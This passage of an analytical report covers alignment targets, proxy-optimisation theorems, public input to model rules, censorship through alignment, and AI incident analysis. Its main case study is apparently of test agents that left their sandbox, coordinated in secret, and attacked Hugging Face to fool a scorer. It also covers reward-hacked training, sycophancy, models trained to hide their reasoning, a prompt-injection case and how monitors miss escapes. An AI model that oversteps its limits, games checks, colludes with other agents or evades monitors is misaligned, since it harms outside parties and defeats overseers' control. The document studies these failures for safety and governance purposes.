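Gabriel found difficulties with all six. Following an instruction literally can defeat its purpose. For example, an agent that developers had trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. Intentions can be ill-informed or malicious. Behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for people, since they act on addictions, spite and prejudices about how others should live. People can still have cruel aims when they are better informed. Stealing can be in someone's interest, and one person's interests often conflict with another's.

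Gabriel preferred values, in the form of principles, because a principle can combine several of the other targets. For example, a principle could let the gambler direct her assistant as she likes unless this harms somebody else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It suggests treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about real choices they had made. The gambler's answers would show a developer what she values, but not what to do when her values conflict with her children's.

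The choice of target is partly political because it determines who benefits and who can overrule whom. An assistant that follows a gambler's interests overrules her, and one that follows her past behaviour makes money for the betting company. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities learn to want less. A patient who has had poor care all her life may ask a medical chatbot for very little. A developer who chose preferences as the chatbot's target has in effect decided that she should get very little.

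Data about what people do cannot settle what an AI system should be aligned with. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people need to agree on principles collectively, because otherwise some will impose their views on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the other people whom an assistant affects.

### When one kind of alignment worsens another

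*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three goals, and that work on one can set back another. "Task reliability" means a system does what its users or developers want. "Social judiciousness" means its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means a very capable system does not pursue aims of its own that are dangerous to people.

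A recommendation program that maximises clicks may do its task reliably and still make its users addicted or more polarised. Avoiding social harm can also conflict with avoiding an AI takeover. A model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but if it also understands its own situation better, it may be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

Another conflict concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can make such a model look better behaved by training it not to write anything alarming, but Jha and colleagues cite research in which this training taught a model to hide its intentions.

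The evidence for these conflicts consists of examples, which don't show how large or common the conflicts are. The example about hidden reasoning is the strongest, because researchers have observed the effect. The claim that more truthful models will be better schemers is a prediction about future systems. Developers can avoid some of the conflicts, for instance by monitoring a model's reasoning without training on it.

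The ambiguity matters for regulation. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish between these goals. Checking for demographic bias requires very different methods from checking whether a model can copy itself to other computers, so a company could pass an "alignment audit" that didn't test for the risk its regulator had in mind.

### What happens to things the target leaves out

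Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the theorem that Hadfield-Menell later presented at the Stanford workshop, about a proxy that leaves out some of the goods a person cares about. The main assumptions are:

- The person always prefers more of each good.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one good only by reducing another.
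- The proxy rises whenever any good it includes rises, and ignores the rest.
- The machine keeps improving the proxy until it can go no further.
- Each good has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted good will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that good slightly and using the freed resources to increase a good that the score includes, so it would not yet have settled.

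For example, suppose a machine divides a budget of 10 units among four goods, and the person's utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each extra unit of a good therefore adds less utility than the one before. The best division gives 2.5 units to each good, for a utility of 4 × √2.5, or about 6.3. If the proxy includes only two of the goods, the machine gives 5 units to each of them and none to the other two, and utility falls to 2 × √5, or about 4.5.

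The loss is limited here because the example assumes that no good can fall below zero. In practice some can, as when a company runs up debts or a factory poisons a river. Suppose the two omitted goods can fall to −100, each unit below zero lowers the person's score by one point, and the machine can use everything it removes from them.

| | Each counted good | Each omitted good | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
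| All four goods count | 2.5 | none omitted | 6.3 |
| Two omitted, minimum of 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Two omitted, minimum of −100 | 105 | −100 | −180 |

The two counted goods then add about 20 points, while the omitted ones lower the total by 200. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result covers cases like this. If pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted good can fall far enough, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. This holds whichever goods the designer leaves out and however the machine optimises.

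The harm may not be visible at first. In the paper's example, a website recommends content using a proxy that combines advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement. The proxy leaves out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, which are harder to measure. Overall utility rises for a while, then levels off and falls. A company that stopped optimizing the proxy early enough would have done some good, but the theorem assumes that it doesn't stop.

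Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the machine leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, but designers may not know what they have left out. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as some goods matter more than others, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The power to revise a target may therefore matter more than choosing the first one.

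A complete list of goods would not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. The proxy reward matches the true reward except that it also gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward. The agent stays in the intermediate state permanently, because after reaching the goal it would have to wait a very long time before it could earn more reward.

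### When omitted goods are omitted people

In Hadfield-Menell's reinterpretation, each good belongs to a different person. In the example with a minimum of zero, the two people whose goods count then go from 1.6 points each to 2.2, while the other two drop from 1.6 each to zero.

The mistake is much harder to correct when the four goods belong to four people rather than one. A single person who cares about all four loses by the omission and has a reason to fix the proxy. With four people, the two whose goods the proxy includes gain about 41%, and if they also control the system, they have a reason to leave the proxy as it is.

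But real goods are often linked, as the workshop audience objected. Suppose the first person cares about the quality of the town's water and the third drinks the same water. A machine that improves the water for the first person also improves it for the third, even if nobody considered the third.

Such links protect only some people, and they can also do harm. If the first person wants cheap electricity and the fourth lives beside the power station, serving the first may hurt the fourth even when resources are plentiful. The theorem is a good reason to find out who is missing from a target and what happens to them, but it does not show that everyone developers forget will end up with nothing.

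### Two early attempts to ask the public

According to Valenzuela and Harding, two projects presented at the 2023 Stanford workshop tried to include more people. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for training a model. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own for others to vote on. The project kept the rules with enough support.

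The public's list of rules differed significantly from the one Anthropic's researchers had written. The team trained one model on each list and found the two models equally capable. The model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, but a difference this small is weak evidence that the public's rules were better.

Google DeepMind's STELA project held focus groups in the United States with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans. Participants discussed examples of a model's output, and researchers turned the discussions into rules, which experts in fields such as human rights then reviewed. The rules differed from developers' rules in important ways, and participants said the process had helped them feel empowered.

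The groups in the study had limited power in practice, because the researchers still wrote the rules. Audience members doubted that a study run by a leading AI company could make the result democratically legitimate. They also questioned the choice of groups, asking for instance whether the white working class should have been included.

The voting in Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more direct influence, but a rule needed broad support to be adopted. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 participants are blind and all support a rule about describing images, while the other 950 split evenly. The rule gets 52.5% of the vote and fails if it needs 60%. Requiring consensus can therefore leave out the people the theorem suggests developers should worry about.

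*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a stronger proposal, Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies would draft principles that AI systems must follow. Participants would have real authority over developers if a government were willing to enforce their decisions.

### Owners, governments and censors

The owner of an AI system can easily change what it is aligned with, without a public process or any say from users. In 2025, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, that he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and gender. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) reports that Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to each conversation. An instruction to be more "politically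 incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods help whoever controls the model, including censors. They describe three points at which a censor can intervene:

- Before training, a company can remove facts or opinions from the data. This is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned.
- During later training, a company can choose raters who share its politics, or write its politics into the model's principles.
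- Once the model is in use, a system prompt or a filter can change or block its answers. This is cheap and quick but superficial.

China provides evidence for all three. Companies there filter politically sensitive material out of training data. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

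Censorship can spread without anyone intending it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when people ask about them in simplified Chinese, because the training text available in that language has already passed through state censorship.

All alignment suppresses some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to distinguish misuse from ordinary safety work. They count alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge what was done. By this definition, making a model refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is misuse, but making it refuse to explain how to build a bomb is not.

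They do not show how much censors have gained from recent alignment research. A government can ban foreign models, and keyword filters are much older than language models. The argument is most convincing for research on preventing jailbreaks. A dissident looking for banned history may use the same trick as a criminal looking for weapon instructions, so a defence that stops one will often stop the other.

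Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned models can help criminals and will become more dangerous as they act with less supervision. They recommend openness to auditors, tests for what a model withholds, and competition between many developers. The tests seem especially useful, since outsiders could run them even when the censor is a government. Competition gives users alternatives, but it is a more awkward remedy because adding competitors also made disaster more likely in most versions of Armstrong's race model.

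### Whether the choice of target can wait

Many technical researchers would reply that getting a system to follow any target at all is a separate problem that must be solved first, and Soares considered it the harder one. A strong version of this view, which Gabriel calls the "simple thesis," is that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later.

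A good argument for this order is that people who disagree about almost everything else agree that an AI should not kill everyone. Researchers can work on preventing that without first settling what the gambler's assistant should do. Also, even a perfectly fair set of principles would be useless if no system reliably followed it.

Gabriel doubted that the two problems are fully separate, because the training method may limit which values a system can follow. Reinforcement learning maximises a score, which suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as total happiness. A developer can easily reward a hospital system for the number of lives it saves, but a patient's right to refuse treatment is a limit on what the system may do to increase that number.

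Since Gabriel wrote in 2020, developers have learned to train models on written principles, which can include rights. This weakens his point, although a model trained on a principle may still break it. His other objection holds up better. If a system learns values from people, somebody has to decide which people it learns from, and whether to include those who behave cruelly.

Under the simple thesis, a successful alignment method would work equally well for any target, including a censor's. Companies already choose a target every time they release a model to the public, even though the technical problem hasn't been solved.

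### A fair process and its rules

Großmann thinks "alignment with human values" is not well defined. People disagree about what the target should be, and even when they agree, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. Their values also change over time, partly because of AI, so a model could help change the standard by which people later judge it. For example, people who get used to letting AI systems act on their behalf may come to approve of systems they would have rejected earlier.

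Even narrow targets involve choices that people could dispute. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language program deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with this choice, but it still required a judgement about which associations are harmful.

These are good reasons not to speak of human values as a single known target. Großmann accepts that they don't rule out aligning an AI system with a written target, such as a list of permitted actions. That still leaves the question of who should write it.

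Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", as too incomplete to guide systems that affect many people in different settings. They also think developers owe a justification to everyone a system affects, including people with very different moral beliefs. A fair process could provide that justification without first establishing whose beliefs are true.

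Großmann considers choosing an AI system's values through a fair process more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct. But he argues that this only moves the problem, because people then have to define a fair process.

The division of the 10-unit budget can depend heavily on that definition. Suppose the four people divide it by majority vote. Three of them can agree to leave out the fourth and take 3.3 units each, making each about 15% better off than under an equal split. If the decision has to be unanimous, the fourth person can block this, but any one person can also block every other proposal. Both rules treat the voters equally but can produce very different results.

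Moving the question from values to procedures may still be progress, because a procedure can be easier to agree on. For example, people who disagree deeply about religion or taxes often accept the result of the same election. Agreeing on a procedure is harder for AI, because a model may have users in a hundred countries that do not share one.

Somebody also has to apply the principles once the process has produced them. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) cites studies in which raters used a set of principles to compare a model's answers. In a substantial share of cases, the principles conflicted or did not favour either answer. A fair vote could produce both a rule to respect the gambler's choices and a rule to protect her children, and the assistant would still have to decide what to do with the savings.

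Laws have the same weakness, which is one reason countries have judges and appeals. Participants at the Stanford workshop raised this about Collective Constitutional AI. Citizens can challenge a political constitution in court or protest against it, and the participants wanted people to have comparable ways to respond to a model's constitution, during and after training.

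## What recent AI incidents show about causes

When an AI system does serious harm, investigators can ask whether a better-aligned model would have prevented it, and whether a better-run company would have. The answer to both can be yes, because an accident usually depends on several causes and removing one may be enough to prevent it. The answers differ across three cases from 2025 and 2026, though only the attack on Hugging Face is publicly documented in detail.

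### How investigators sort causes

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the causes of an accident into four levels. Suppose a pilot lands too fast and runs off the runway. The landing is the unsafe act, and fog and tiredness are preconditions for it. The supervisor's decision to give a tired crew another flight is unsafe supervision, and the airline's shortage of pilots is an organisational influence. An investigator who looks only at the landing will recommend more pilot training, and the next tired crew may make the same mistake.

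Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this practice to AI and sort causes into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a task or setting, such as an unclear request or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly. The term "cognitive error" describes visible behaviour and does not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

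Public information is often not enough to determine which kind of error occurred. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Developers would need to improve detection in the first case and alignment in the second. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep records of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and to share them with investigators.

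Their scheme covers developers' design choices but has no separate level for the managers who supervise a system. Someone who used it alone might record that a safeguard was off without asking who had turned it off. The upper levels of HFACS do cover management.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents have no culprit at any level. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in 1984.

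Perrow was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. A system of 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact, and a system of 200 parts has 19,900. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. When a system is both, small faults that would be harmless separately will sometimes combine into a disaster, even under flawless management. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable, though they may be rare. He concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

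Perrow was more pessimistic than Leveson, whose hazard analysis assumes that people can find dangerous interactions and control them. Perrow's theory is easy to apply too widely, since in hindsight almost any accident looks like an unlucky combination of events. A reasonable check is to ask whether anyone had both the information and the time to prevent the accident.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

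On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company had made several changes, including one to take more account of users' feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

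OpenAI gave more detail a week later. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believed the changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Ratings are a proxy objective, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, largely because users in the trial had liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether users were pleased.

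Better alignment would have prevented the problem almost by definition, since the fault lay in what the training rewarded. But OpenAI did not need a scientific advance to avoid it. Researchers had shown by 2023 that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, and OpenAI would probably have caught the problem if it had tested for sycophancy or delayed the launch until it understood its testers' doubts. The combination of harmless-looking changes fits Perrow's account of complex interactions, but his theory also requires tight coupling, which leaves little room for delay, and nothing forced OpenAI to launch that week.

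### How the Hugging Face attack developed

The July 2026 attack began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days, and turned off several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

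OpenAI's technical report shows that the trouble had started two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training received tasks that needed files they could not reach, and began leaving each other notes on an internal service | No response on record |
| 26 May | Some agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this at around the same time |
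| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the internal service | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | Staff rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
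| 16–21 July | Agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

### The case that the model was misaligned

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence about the agents' conduct. Two of the three researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

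The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part. According to Platformer, a search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting a human.

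The agents also made a factual mistake. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. No such check existed, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Ezell and colleagues would call this mistake an error of understanding and the decision to attack an error of choice. Correcting the mistake might have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have cheated.

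OpenAI traces the tendency partly to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. It took over the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

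A model that stopped when it recognised a limit would have prevented the attack, even with every other fault in place. It would have to do this very reliably, because a single agent found the exposed passwords and later made the first breach. But if the other agents had refused to join, that agent would have had far less help.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

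### The case that it was a normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the attack. It argues that complex technology makes such incidents inevitable and that society should use them to prepare for worse ones. It cites as a precedent the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first national team for computer emergencies, although a working international network took more than 15 years to build.

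OpenAI similarly blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. Each had a fairly innocent origin. Persistence is useful in difficult work, and OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool.

The figures support the idea that these factors interacted. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also had more time to find the board.

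But the history fits only part of Perrow's theory, because a system that allows two months for correction is not tightly coupled. Events did move quickly once the attack was under way. On 11 July, agents took only about 11 and a half hours to go from the first leak of data to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Before that, however, OpenAI had had 64 days since the first episode in training. It also had most of the relevant information. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's staff had seen both the message board and the unauthorised internet access.

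### The case that OpenAI missed warnings

The four levels of HFACS show how much happened before any agent touched Hugging Face.

| Level | Causes in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Training sometimes rewarded cheating, and OpenAI later decided that it needed clearer rules on who can stop a test |
| Unsafe supervision | Staff let the run continue after the June alert, and testing resumed two days after they found that agents had taken over an internal service |
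| Preconditions | Impossible tasks, very large budgets, missing safeguards and a service through which agents could reach each other |
| Unsafe act | Agents attacked an outside company although they recognised that this was out of scope |

The most revealing failure was in communication. On 27 June, the on-call staff learned that agents were using a message board. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. A hazard analysis would describe these leaders as controllers without the feedback they needed.

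They therefore treated the problem as a software flaw and fixed it, but did not address what the model had learned. The research model had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available. Within a day of the restart, its agents had built another board by a different method.

There were also more general warnings. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to an incident like this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that exercises in April and June 2025 simulated a loss of control at an AI company and showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

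Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. In May, the notes must have been a tiny part of everything OpenAI's agents were writing, and an employee who stopped every odd run would have stopped much harmless research. The 27 June decision is harder to excuse, because by then staff had traced the alert to a particular test of hacking skills. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

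A better-run company would therefore very probably have prevented the attack. It could have removed the impossible tasks, stopped the run in June, or examined the model before restarting. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run, so the promised rules about who must respond and when they must pause a test may matter more than the monitoring.

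### How far the surroundings changed the model's behaviour

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to break into nearby systems during ExploitGym. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, probably fewer, because many agents joined only after seeing others succeed.

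This finding complicates both readings. Different surroundings greatly reduced the model's bad behaviour, so its conduct was not fixed. Yet people who put alignment first can reply that a model whose restraint depends on its instructions is poorly aligned, and that someone will eventually run it without those instructions. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave some safeguards off, because it wanted to know what the models could do at their most dangerous, but such tests also need the strongest containment.

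How people interpret an incident affects whom they blame. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents as "civilizations", critics told him that this distracted from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security, according to Fortune (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since the agents chose to attack, and OpenAI trained them, gave them the opportunity and let the run continue.

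### Tests that reached real companies by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. The OECD incident monitor's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) groups these cases with OpenAI's. It describes both companies' agents as having escaped controlled environments, and reports that the incidents led members of Congress to demand testimony and stricter oversight.

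Similar incidents may have different causes. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack an imaginary firm inside a simulation, but staff mistakenly connect the test to the real internet. The agent then breaks into a real firm with a similar name. If nothing showed that the firm was real, the agent did what its developer asked, and better alignment would not have helped. Checking the connection before the test would have prevented the breach.

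If there were clear signs that the firm was real, the agent's part in the harm depends on whether it noticed them. If it overlooked them, a more capable model might have avoided the error. If it noted them in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, it made the same kind of choice as OpenAI's agents, and better alignment could have prevented the harm despite the faulty set-up. An investigator would need the agent's exact instructions and its reasoning to tell which happened.

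Either way, the organisation had the first chance to prevent the breach, because people had set up the test. Responsibility can become unclear if a developer hires a contractor to set up the test. The contractor may not know how capable the new model is, and the developer may not know exactly how the test connects to the outside world.

A contractor that works for several developers can also repeat the same mistake at each of them. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of misconfiguring a test, the chance that all three would do so would be 1 in 8,000. If one contractor with the same 5% chance of error supplied a shared set-up to all three, it would be 5%. Incidents at several companies could then look like a general failure of AI models when they had a single organisational cause. Investigators should find out who built each test before they count such incidents as separate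 evidence.

### What outsiders could examine

Companies control most of the evidence about these cases. OpenAI itself explained the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic disclosed its own misconfigured tests. Tech Policy Press points out that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what outside researchers can see. Hugging Face was an exception because it detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

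Three cases are also too few to show how often each cause matters. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or inventing results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had provided their most capable internal models for the report. The incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but to calculate a rate, researchers would also have to count the times when agents had similar opportunities to misbehave and did not.

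On 28 July 2026, METR called for systematic investigations of such incidents, led, or at least reviewed in depth, by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would describe the misconduct, including which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as particular training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would remove that cause.

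The review by Wijk and colleagues began soon afterwards and met only some of these conditions.

| What METR wants in a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
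| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| An assessment of the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. But they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the evidence about how training caused the misconduct comes only from the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents.

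The transcripts were also too long for a person to read, often running to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. A second review with a model from another developer would be a useful check.

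### An experiment on the causes

METR suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Investigators could use this method to compare the two main explanations. They would retrain the research model without the rewarded cheating, then test the original and retrained versions in a sealed environment with imitation companies as targets, under both the July conditions and OpenAI's new ones.

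If the retrained model respected its limits even with impossible tasks and missing safeguards, better training would have been enough to prevent the attack. If the original model misbehaved but the new monitoring caught it and staff stopped the run in time, better management would have been enough. Both could be true. If the changes worked only in combination, the companies would need both.

Each comparison would need many runs with large groups of agents, because a discovery by one agent can change what hundreds of others do. The staff should not know which runs will go wrong, or the test will exaggerate how well they respond.

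Outsiders currently need OpenAI's permission to carry out this experiment because the company has locked away the research model. In a Common Dreams article, Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Such a body would also need access to the models and enough computing power and technical staff to run them safely.

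## How technical and institutional work are combined

Several schemes from 2026 combine technical work with institutional rules, as the proposed federal accident board does. But some critics of alignment research think the two compete for the same money and people.

### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Casper wants the field to put institutions before alignment, while the commenter who compared alignment research with laboratory containment thinks different groups can work on both at once.

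Both can be right, because two kinds of work can compete for a budget and still depend on each other for their effect. Suppose a safety technique prevents a share e of failures wherever companies use it, and they use it in a share u of their systems. Then

share of failures prevented = e × u

Suppose a technique prevents 90% of failures in the systems that use it, but companies use it in only 20% of their systems. It then prevents 18% of all failures. Making it perfect would raise this only to 20%, while getting companies to use it in 30% of their systems would raise it to 27%. If everyone already used a technique that prevented only 20% of failures, the next researcher would do much more good by improving it. Casper in effect believes that good techniques go unused, while Soares believes that nobody has a good enough technique for future systems.

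Neither side of this dispute gave totals for funding or staff, and reliable current figures are hard to find. The commenter guessed that one large funder and one careers organisation split their efforts about equally between technical alignment and governance, but admitted not knowing the ratios. Casper pointed to the many people who study deception, the inner workings of models and the supervision of advanced systems. The commenter called this circular, because any count of alignment researchers will show that they do alignment research.

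A better count would also have to classify people who do both kinds of work. For example, a researcher who tests a company's monitoring software and publishes the findings is doing technical work for an institutional purpose. The two kinds of work probably compete most for donors' money and executives' attention. They compete less for staff, because few people can both train a model and draft a statute.

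### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use it to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

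OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable.

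OpenAI's safety guidelines for training frontier AI combine technical measures with rules for managers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical measures including removing tasks that reward cheating, strengthening the sandboxes (sealed computer environments) in which models train, and monitoring agents live. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

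Suppose OpenAI wants to train a coding model for another month. The main claim of a very short safety case, invented here but based on these guidelines, might be that the extra month will not cause serious harm outside the company. Four smaller claims would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Staff and AI agents have checked the tasks, and the scoring penalises exploits | Some tasks are impossible without cheating |
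| The model cannot reach the internet | OpenAI's strongest models tried to escape the sandbox and failed | The new model is better at escaping than the models that tested it |
| A monitor notices attempts to escape | It caught 95% of the misbehaviour that testers planted | The model stops writing down what it intends to do |
| Somebody stops the run in time | Staff passed a drill with a realistic alert | Staff see a real alert and judge it harmless |

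The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then read the case. If the evidence on monitoring did not convince the head of safety, the run would not continue, even if the other two approved it.

The argument depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. For example, if the model makes 10,000 escape attempts during the month and the sandbox fails to stop 1% of them, 100 get through. If the monitor misses 5% of all attempts and the failures are independent, five of those 100 go unnoticed. But an attempt clever enough to beat the sandbox may also be harder to notice. If the monitor misses half of these attempts, 50 go unnoticed. The reviewers should therefore ask how well the monitor detects successful escapes in particular, because its detection rate across all attempts may be much higher.

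### The power to stop a run

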